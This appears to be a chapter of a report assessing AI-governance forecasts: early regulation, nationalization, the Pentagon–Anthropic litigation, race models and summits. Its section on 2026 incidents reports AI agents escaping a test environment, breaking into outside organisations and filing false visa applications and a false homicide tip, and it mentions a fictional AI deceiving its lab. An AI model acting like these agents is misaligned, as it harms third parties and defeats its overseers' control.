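The first real test of the delay claim came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused, but no government imposed one.

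Italy's data protection authority acted on 30 March for a different reason, to protect privacy. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing the lack of age checks and a bug that had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details ten days earlier. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. The order was legally binding and came only four months after ChatGPT's release. The authority could move that quickly because it already existed and had a law to enforce.

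In April 2023 Britain committed £100 million to a taskforce on large AI models. Ministers presented it largely as a way to build national capability, but it became a safety body over the following months. It is hard to say how much of the original decision came from fear rather than ambition.

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, also supported an agency, while IBM's witness wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Two weeks later hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced what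 became the Bletchley summit, and in October President Biden signed his executive order on AI.

No AI disaster preceded these measures. The American reporting requirement and the British testing body were the ones most clearly aimed at the danger the scenarios described.

Yudkowsky predicted that any general panic would be a coincidence, perhaps set off by a Hollywood film. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible*, whose villain is an AI, and found more to worry about. Biden's staff had already been working on AI for months, so the film probably mattered little.

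### Do policy windows explain the timing?

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon gave an account of how governments can act without a disaster. He distinguished between the problems officials are paying attention to, the proposals specialists have ready, and the political situation, such as the public mood or a new administration. These develop largely independently. A *policy window* is a short period in which they coincide, so that a law or programme can pass. An election or a change of mood can open one, and so can a disaster. For example, the bill that became the American drug law of 1962 was already in Congress when the news about thalidomide arrived.

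Much of 2023 fits this description. ChatGPT made AI a problem that officials had to take a position on. AI companies were asking for regulation, so there was little organised opposition at first. Some proposals were also ready. In January, the US standards agency, NIST, published an AI risk management guide that Congress had ordered two years earlier.

Saying that governments acted because a policy window was open is circular if the only evidence for the window is that they acted. Kingdon's account also doesn't explain why the window opened after ChatGPT and not in 2020, after GPT-3. The likely reason is that anyone could use ChatGPT for free, and one bank estimated that about 100 million people were doing so within two months. Since that explanation relies on facts about the product, the idea of a window adds little to an account of the timing.

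Kingdon's theory is better at explaining which proposals succeeded. Italy used an existing privacy law, Britain used money that ministers could allocate themselves, and Biden relied partly on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Licensing had powerful supporters, but it needed a new agency and a new law from a divided Congress, and Congress did not enact it. A reader of Kingdon could have predicted that outcome on the day Altman testified.

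### How far the evidence should move us

Two hypotheses could explain when governments take serious action on a new technology. Under the *disaster* hypothesis, they hardly ever do so until the technology has caused a disaster. Under the *attention* hypothesis, strong public attention is often enough. The evidence is that governments took serious action within a year of ChatGPT's release. All the probabilities below are invented to show the method.

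| | Disaster hypothesis | Attention hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before 2023 | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of early action if the hypothesis is true | 10% | 60% |
| The two multiplied | 6% | 24% |
| Belief afterwards | 20% | 80% |

Each figure in the last row is one of the products divided by the sum of both, 30%. Someone who initially leaned towards the disaster hypothesis should now consider it fairly unlikely, because early action was six times as probable under the other hypothesis.

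The result depends heavily on how strong a claim the disaster hypothesis makes. A more careful pessimist might say governments take easy steps at any time but take difficult ones only after a disaster. Reporting rules and testing bodies are fairly easy steps, so early action on them might have a 50% chance on that view. The products are then 30% and 24%, and belief in the pessimist's hypothesis falls only from 60% to about 56%. The events of 2023 are therefore almost no evidence against this version, although they are strong evidence against the claim that governments wait for a disaster before acting at all.

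The British and American governments were responding to the same products and talking to the same companies, so the second case adds much less evidence than the first. Multiplying by six twice would lower the probability of the disaster hypothesis to 4%, but that would treat the two cases as independent. The table also leaves out other explanations, such as rivalry with China. That rivalry explains the American export controls on chips, which came the month before ChatGPT's release and were not a response to an AI disaster or a surge of public attention.

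### The incidents of 2026

Governments received something much closer to a warning shot in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI agents had entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission. *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported renewed calls for regulation. The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own models, according to *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* (Zimmermann, 2026). By the end of July, Anthropic had found that its models had broken into three outside organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but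 a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

An AI breaking out of a test is very close to the standard example of a warning shot. It was not a disaster, so the strict claim that a disaster would awaken governments to act still gets the verdict "condition not met". The incidents can be used to test the bolder claim that a warning shot is enough to bring adequate action.

Some American measures came too early to count as responses to a disaster. In *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), Ben Finley of the Associated Press reported that Trump had signed an order letting the government vet advanced models for up to a month before release if their developers agreed. Ten days later, the administration required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models. Finley also reported that in a joint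 test, Anthropic's Mythos model found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours, though the official who revealed this said the model could not necessarily have exploited them that quickly. By June, officials therefore had some evidence of what such models might do to government systems.

After the July disclosures, House Democrats questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. At the end of September, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, urged Congress to investigate. Toh's *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026) called for the government to examine systemic failures to guide meaningful regulation.

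On 9 October, the White House made its firmest demand, telling every AI company to report and repair incidents involving its models. Anthropic had just told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department website. Philadelphia police also reported that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip about a homicide. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes the leaders of the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, as saying that reporting and repairing such incidents "is not optional". Before the demand, the administration's approach had been voluntary, at least in name.

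As Curi and colleagues point out, the task force did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply. In its statement, it mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories but no statute or penalty, so the demand does not appear to create a clear new legal duty. It is still more than Soares would have predicted, which is roughly nothing. The demand came eleven weeks after the first reports about Hugging Face. Congress took only slightly longer to pass a drug law in 1962, but it already had a bill waiting, and thalidomide had injured thousands of children. In this case, a State Department official said that nobody had processed any of the visa applications and that the department's systems had not been compromised.

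The demand also came on the same day that Anthropic contacted the task force. The commenter who answered Soares in 2022 suggested that governments respond better when a danger is likely to affect the decision-makers personally. The July break-ins hit other organisations, while the October incident involved the government's own website. This is only one comparison, and the earlier incidents had probably made officials more willing to act. If the pattern holds, governments' responses may depend as much on who is harmed first as on how much harm is done.

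## States taking over AI development

Governments might take AI development out of private hands, which writers usually call nationalization. Strictly, the word means that a state takes ownership of a company or project, but in debates about AI people also use it for defense contracts, security clearances and compulsory testing. No state has taken ownership of an American developer of frontier models. In the loosest sense, nationalization had already happened before anyone predicted it, because the Pentagon has paid for AI research since the 1960s.

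### Six levels of state control

A scale makes it harder to slide from one meaning to another.

| Level | What the state does | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Buys a product and bargains over the terms | An army buys trucks |
| Reporting duties | Makes companies disclose what they are doing | Banks report large cash deposits |
| Security requirements | Sets rules on who may work on or use a technology, and how companies must guard it | Defense suppliers put only cleared staff on secret work |
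| Soft nationalization | Directs a private company through contracts, security rules or emergency powers, without owning it | Washington ran the American railways from 1917 to 1920 while shareholders kept them |
| State-led project | Sets the goal, pays for the work and directs it | The Manhattan Project |
| Full ownership | Owns the company and can replace its managers | Britain's coal industry from 1947 |

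Procurement and soft nationalization are easy to confuse because both can work through contracts. One test is whether the company can refuse and carry on with the rest of its business. A firm that turns down an army contract loses one customer. If it would also lose its other customers by refusing, or if the law doesn't let it refuse, the state is acting as more than a buyer.

Security requirements can also turn into soft nationalization. Requiring every developer to guard its models is regulation, but officials take over part of the managers' job when they start deciding what a particular developer trains or whom it may serve.

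In the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, the US government owned the plants and set the goal, but DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos. Even that project was therefore not a nationalization in the strict sense. Someone who calls for "a Manhattan Project for AI" may want the state to run the work, or may only want it to spend a lot of money.

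### Why a state might step in

Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that if AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days or weeks, the leading project may finish before any rival can catch up. It would then have a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. No government would want a rival to have such a lead, and few would be comfortable leaving it with a private company. Bostrom therefore expected that governments would probably try to nationalize any project on their territory that they thought was close to such a takeoff. A powerful state might also steal a foreign project, or destroy one it could not steal.

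This is a firmer claim than the sentence Carrigan criticizes, in which an advanced project "could" be nationalized, but it applies only if officials believe that a takeoff is near. They are closer to believing that than they were in 2014, and the Trump administration has a task force named after superintelligence. But the administration's dealings with AI companies don't suggest that it expects a takeoff at any of them soon.

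Bostrom also expected intelligence agencies to monitor the leading projects, though he thought this would be fairly hard for AI because a researcher needed only a personal computer. Training a frontier model now takes enormous data centers, which are difficult to hide and which only a few companies can afford. This makes monitoring easier than he expected, which strengthens his argument. The monitoring has also been more cooperative than he imagined. In October 2024 Biden told the National Security Agency to develop the ability to run classified tests of how useful AI models are in cyberattacks. Developers had mostly agreed to such testing, so the agencies did not need to spy on them.

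Aschenbrenner reached a similar conclusion about takeovers and dated the government's project to 2027 or 2028. In a summary reproduced by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he says that no startup can handle superintelligence. Much of his argument rests on rivalry with China. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports his warning that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months unless they built much stronger defenses. On this view, the national security establishment will end up running the research because no one else can protect it.

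Aschenbrenner's forecast covers a wide range of outcomes. He allows that the project could look like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, which would be procurement. The labs could also merge and move to a secure site, which would be a state-led project. Those outcomes are four levels apart on the scale, so the forecast is much more likely to prove right than it sounds. People often describe it more narrowly, as nationalization. For example, the blogger Philipp Dubach writes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner calls for the largest peacetime industrial nationalization in American history.

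In the *AI 2027* scenario, China nationalizes AI research in mid-2026. The leading companies pool their work in a collective centered on one firm, DeepCent, and most new chips go to a secure zone beside a nuclear power station. This arrangement falls between a state-led project and full state ownership.

The fictional American company, OpenBrain, stays private throughout. After Chinese spies steal one of its models in early 2027, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. Later that year, after a leak reveals that OpenBrain's newest AI may be deceiving the company, officials use a contract to set up a committee through which they help run it. They consider replacing the chief executive but back down when employees protest. By the end, OpenBrain has gradually come under soft nationalization.

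### Would a takeover be wise, or even necessary?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues against an American Manhattan Project for AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that such a project assumes China would not interfere while the United States built a weapon that could dominate it, and that China would be more likely to sabotage the project. China could start with spying and covert interference, then launch cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, and eventually threaten to bomb them.

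The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a deterrent called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the attempt. The paper argues that this deterrent already more or less exists, and that governments should make it stable instead of testing it.

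This is a good argument against announcing a race for domination, but a weaker one about who should own the labs. China would have the same reason to sabotage a private American company if it feared the company was about to build superintelligence, and the company would probably have worse defenses than a government project. Bostrom had already mentioned that states might destroy foreign projects, as part of the same scenario in which they nationalize their own.

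Convergence Analysis, a nonprofit that studies AI scenarios, made a different objection in *Soft Nationalization: How the US Government Will Control AI Labs* (2024). Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke agreed with Aschenbrenner that national security concerns would draw the government in. But they thought a single consolidated project was unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons. The AI industry had attracted more than $1 trillion of private funding and employed tens of thousands of people, which made it very unlike nuclear physics in 1942. Courts might also block a takeover, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 when it stopped President Truman from taking over the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

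In one forecast, the government relies on smaller measures, such as security clearances, export controls and conditions in contracts, and adds more as its worries grow. It takes over completely only as a last resort. This seems the most realistic of the forecasts, because governments usually prefer tools they already have. But it is hard to disprove, because almost any new rule for AI companies could count as another such measure. It would be clearly wrong only if the government seized a lab outright or left the whole industry alone.

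### What Washington did with money and ownership

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. In his essay "Situational Awareness", published five months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner had expected Washington to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether it needed such a program. The essay may be part of the reason the question came up sooner.

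The commission proposed procurement on a huge scale with some emergency powers, a less dramatic plan than its name suggested. It wanted Congress to give the executive branch money and multi-year authority to sign contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to put AI supplies in its highest priority class, so that suppliers would fill those orders first. Congress did not create the programme in 2025. Its closest step was a clause in that year's defense bill requiring the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI.

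Meanwhile, private investors took on the most expensive part of AI development, building data centers. On 21 January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced Stargate, a venture that planned to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. President Trump hosted the announcement at the White House and promised to help the companies get electricity, but the government put in no money, so Stargate was not even a partial state takeover. It also weakens the argument that AI development needs a state project because only a state could afford it.

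In August 2025, the US government acquired about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already promised the company in grants. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The stake therefore gave it very little control, and officials can gain more influence over a company through a single security rule. Intel is also a chipmaker, and no scenario writer had expected it to build superintelligence.

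The Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the closest match in form to a state-led project. The order compares it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. It tells the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, where AI systems can run experiments and test hypotheses to speed up research in fields such as fusion, materials and medicine. It is not the project Aschenbrenner predicted, because the order did not set out to build AGI, appropriated no money and left the frontier developers independent.

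In 2026 government ownership of AI companies became a mainstream political idea, for reasons that had little to do with takeoffs. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported on 5 June that Trump was open to partial government ownership, which the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders also supported. Trump told reporters that it would make Americans partners "in this revolution". Later that month, *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) described him as seeking government stakes in the largest AI firms so that the public could share in their success.

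The idea drew opponents from different camps. Adam Thierer argued in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution produces calls for central control, always in the name of safety, jobs or shared wealth. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accused Republicans of hypocrisy. Others thought a partial stake did not go far enough. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wanted it out of billionaires' hands.

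Bostrom and Aschenbrenner expected security to be the motive for a takeover, but Trump and Sanders mostly talked about who should get the profits. If the government buys shares in AI companies, it could end up owning part of all of them and, as with Intel, having hardly any say in what they build.

The administration's most direct intervention in a company's decisions came in June 2026, when it required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, as Finley reported. This was a security requirement and did not involve shares, but it applied to one company and restricted whom that company could serve, so it came close to soft nationalization. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reported that Anthropic had settled its latest quarrel with the administration, about access to its Fable model,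 by the end of the month. Convergence Analysis could fairly cite this episode as support for its view.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had been in a much longer fight with the Pentagon since the winter. The fullest account of how it began is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company had received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and from July 2025 it had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could choose and attack targets by itself.

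In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

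On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert government systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used to impose reporting requirements, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused two days later.

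On Friday afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), an update for government contractors, noted that no American company had received the designation before. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns.

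The government's later actions did not fit its announcements well. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally approved the designation, the official negotiating with Amodei emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal. In April White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model. By May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the administration was defending the designation in court while trying to work out how to use Mythos against cyber threats. Government lawyers also retreated from Hegseth's boycott. They told Judge Lin that defense contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal briefing.

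Hegseth had relied on two laws, and disputes under the newer one go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore sued in both Washington and California on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the measures in her case on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the newer law. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military supplies during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges nevertheless thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, so they sped up the case.

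Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at the May hearing doubted they could second-guess Hegseth. MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026) reported that the Pentagon refused to reconsider the designation on 3 June. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

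| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law for national security systems, dating from 2010 | A 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Could Claude fail the military? | Anthropic cannot change or switch off a model after delivery, and the Pentagon tests each one first | Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which have already stopped some tasks for government users |
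| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Fair process | Anthropic had no proper chance to respond beforehand | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |

The difference in wording may explain part of the conflict, since "any person" covers an outspoken American supplier much more easily than "an adversary" does. But the judges also disagreed about the government's motive, which the difference in statutes can't explain. Judge Lin was struck by the government's contradictions. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential only days before he declared it a threat, and his department kept negotiating afterwards.

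The appeals judges emphasized the military's uncertainty and mentioned a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to Judge Lin, the episode amounted to an unnamed executive's comment to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

The two rulings can coexist, at least for now. Under the 2018 law, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Judge Lin's ruling went against the government-wide ban and the wider boycott. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted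 that they would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse found three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

### A powerful customer, or something more?

Part of the dispute was ordinary procurement. A buyer can ask for any lawful use and go elsewhere if the seller refuses. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reported. According to a post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through normal channels but instead used a rarely invoked security law.

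Hegseth's boycott went further because it would have made the military's contractors and suppliers stop dealing with Anthropic even on purely civilian work. It therefore fails the test of whether a company can refuse and carry on with the rest of its business. Judge Lin drew the same distinction when she called the measures an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power". The D.C. Circuit did regard the exclusion as a response to a contract dispute, but the two courts were partly describing different measures, since the 2018 law the D.C. Circuit was applying covers only an agency's own supply chain.

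Neither description gives much support to Bostrom's prediction, in which a state takes over a project because it fears what the project is about to create, or fears somebody else getting it. Hegseth was angry about limits on a product that the military had already been using. He threatened a Defense Production Act order, the measure closest to Bostrom's prediction. It would have compelled a private developer to serve the military on the state's terms, which is soft nationalization. He then did almost the opposite and pushed the company away.

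He could do this because he had alternatives. At the February meeting he told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. If one company had a model far ahead of all the others, as in *AI 2027*, refusing to buy from it would hurt the military more than the company, and officials would have to choose between accepting its terms and compelling it to cooperate. The interest in Mythos hints at this, since parts of the government wanted the model while another part was calling its maker a danger. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of how a state would treat a company on the verge of superintelligence.

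The dispute is better evidence about how smoothly a takeover would go. Aschenbrenner expected the labs to join a national effort more or less voluntarily, and the fictional company OpenBrain mostly cooperates with the White House in *AI 2027*. The real company refused a direct demand from the defense secretary, sued him in two courts and won in one. This supports Cheng and Katzke's view that full consolidation would be legally and politically difficult.

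### Which deadlines have passed

| Claim | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: China merges its leading companies' AI research | Mid-2026 | Contradicted |
| *AI 2027*: military and intelligence staff join the leading US lab's security team | Early 2027 | Still open |
| *AI 2027*: officials help run the lab through a joint committee | Late 2027 | Still open |
| Aschenbrenner: a US government AGI project | End of 2028 | Still open |
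| Bostrom: intelligence agencies monitor the leading projects | None | Borne out, mostly by agreement with developers |
| Bostrom: governments try to nationalize projects close to a takeoff | None | Condition not met |
| Convergence Analysis: control through many levers, without ownership | None | Fits so far, but too vague to score |

The prediction that China would centralize its AI research in a collective is the only one here whose date has clearly passed. Beijing directs its AI industry more closely than Washington does, through subsidies, licensing and party influence, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot remain separate companies with competing models. They could secretly belong to a collective, though it would be odd for them to keep competing in public if they did. The prediction was wrong about timing, and could prove less wrong if China centralizes its research next year.

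Aschenbrenner's forecast has two more years to run. None of his more specific markers, such as a merger of the leading labs, has appeared so far. He expected the change to come slowly at first and then all at once, so the lack of visible progress towards it in 2026 is only mild evidence against him. A government attempt to compel a lab to work on its terms would be stronger evidence in his favour, and Hegseth came within a few days of making one in February 2026.

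## Treaties, arms races, and the summits and safety institutes that came

A government that controls its own AI companies still has to worry about those in other countries. Writers before 2023 mostly described two possible outcomes. Under *binding control*, states accept enforceable limits on what they and their companies may build, and someone checks that they comply. In an *unregulated race*, states or companies compete to be first, and no outside rule limits how fast they go or how many precautions they skip. Internationally, governments from 2023 signed non-binding declarations and founded public bodies that test AI models with the developers' permission. These measures fit neither description well.

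### Why a treaty looked valuable and difficult

Sceptics of regulation argued, much as Vinge had, that competition between countries would defeat it. In 2009, Shulman noted that some of them cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation, and examined how AI differs from nuclear weapons in this respect. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) concluded that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but that AI would be harder to control.

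They expected there to be more to gain, partly because a small lead could matter so much. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and Britain followed three years later. If AI systems can design their own successors, a country only months behind may be many generations of technology behind. The leader might then be able to disarm its nuclear-armed rivals safely, something the United States could not easily do even with its nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949.

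The other reason was that advanced AI could cause a catastrophic accident during development, whereas nuclear weapons are mainly dangerous when used. Manhattan Project scientists did consider whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, but their informal calculations suggested this was extremely improbable. Shulman and Armstrong point out that we can therefore learn little from the episode about whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a real risk of that kind. An AI accident would threaten everyone, while most of the benefit of being first would go to the winner.

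Enforcement was the main difficulty. Shulman and Armstrong thought that AI researchers, unlike bomb-makers, needed only skill and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines across the whole territory of every member state. Other countries can punish a state that breaks a nuclear treaty, but a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be too powerful to punish by the time anyone found out. Ordinary AI is also very profitable, and they thought an outright ban would need strong evidence of very high near-term risks.

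The assumption about equipment has proved least accurate, because large data centers are hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on this. The draft treaty, written at MIRI, would have a coalition led by the United States and China cap the size of training runs and track AI chips. No government has taken it up. The claim that enforcement would defeat a treaty gets the verdict "condition not met" because governments have never negotiated a treaty on superintelligence, so they have had none to verify.

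### The race model in numbers

A 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how teams might take large risks even though each wants to avoid a disaster. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

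A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, while at *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s × e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

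*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

If the formula gives a number above 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two bitter rivals and µ = 1, each chooses *s* = ½, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such rivals, *s* falls to one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A larger µ makes everyone safer, because the outcome then depends mostly on skill and skimping on precautions gains little.

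The paper solves two more cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which each team knows every team's capability. The percentages below come from its formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
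| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble and one that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. In the last column, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so closer races are more dangerous. Lower enmity reduces the danger throughout and removes it completely for two ignorant teams.

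Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and agreeing to take more precautions than the equilibrium would produce. Their result about information counts against having governments measure and publish what each company's models can do. However, the model assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is. Real developers don't, and much of a safety institute's work is finding out. The model can therefore show a drawback of sharing information about capabilities, but it leaves out the main benefit of testing.

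### Cooperation in the worldbuilding contest

Fiction depicted binding control in more detail. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute awarded prizes for imagined histories of a good future with AGI. Its *Worldbuilding competition* required entries to be set in 2045, with AGI in existence for at least five years and no major wars or other global catastrophes. The competition had 144 teams.

The first-prize entry was *To Light*, by Mako Yass of New Zealand. The Future of Life Institute describes the entry's central idea as an inspection process, agreed among AI developers, that exposes dangers before anyone releases a system. In the summary by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, the inspection results help rally support for a slowdown, and a global body called AWSAI oversees the safe deployment of strong AI.

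*Peace Through Prophecy*, which won a second prize, describes a world in which government improves before AI policy does. Officials use prediction markets and AI research tools to make wiser decisions, and other countries copy those that do it well. After military AI systems push the United States and China into a brief clash in 2038, the powers sign the Delhi Accords, merge the leading AI projects into one international programme and control the supply of chips. *Core Central*, by a Cambridge team, also won a second prize, according to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). The Future of Life Institute says the team settled on a single centralised AGI system.

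Scoring these entries as failed forecasts would be unfair, because the organisers said that worldbuilding was not prediction and the rules excluded catastrophe. A writer who has to reach a peaceful 2045 needs something to keep AI under control, and a strong international body is an obvious choice. Disaster stories have the opposite bias, because their writers need governments to fail.

*To Light* still came close to one real development. In 2024, two years after the contest, government institutes began testing some models before release, but they left out the scenario's step in which alarming results lead to a slowdown.

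### Four summits

The summits began as a British initiative on safety and grew into much larger events about AI in general. Their official names also changed, from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Seoul Summit, then the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit.

| Summit | Who signed the main declaration | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Serious harm from frontier models |
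| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, without China | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States or Britain | Access, sustainability and investment |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | Development, access and investment |

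None of the declarations is legally binding. The Bletchley signatories agreed that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Getting American and Chinese ministers to sign that statement was a diplomatic success, although it committed them to little beyond further discussion. On the second day, a smaller group of about ten governments, without China, and most of the leading Western developers agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. The summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

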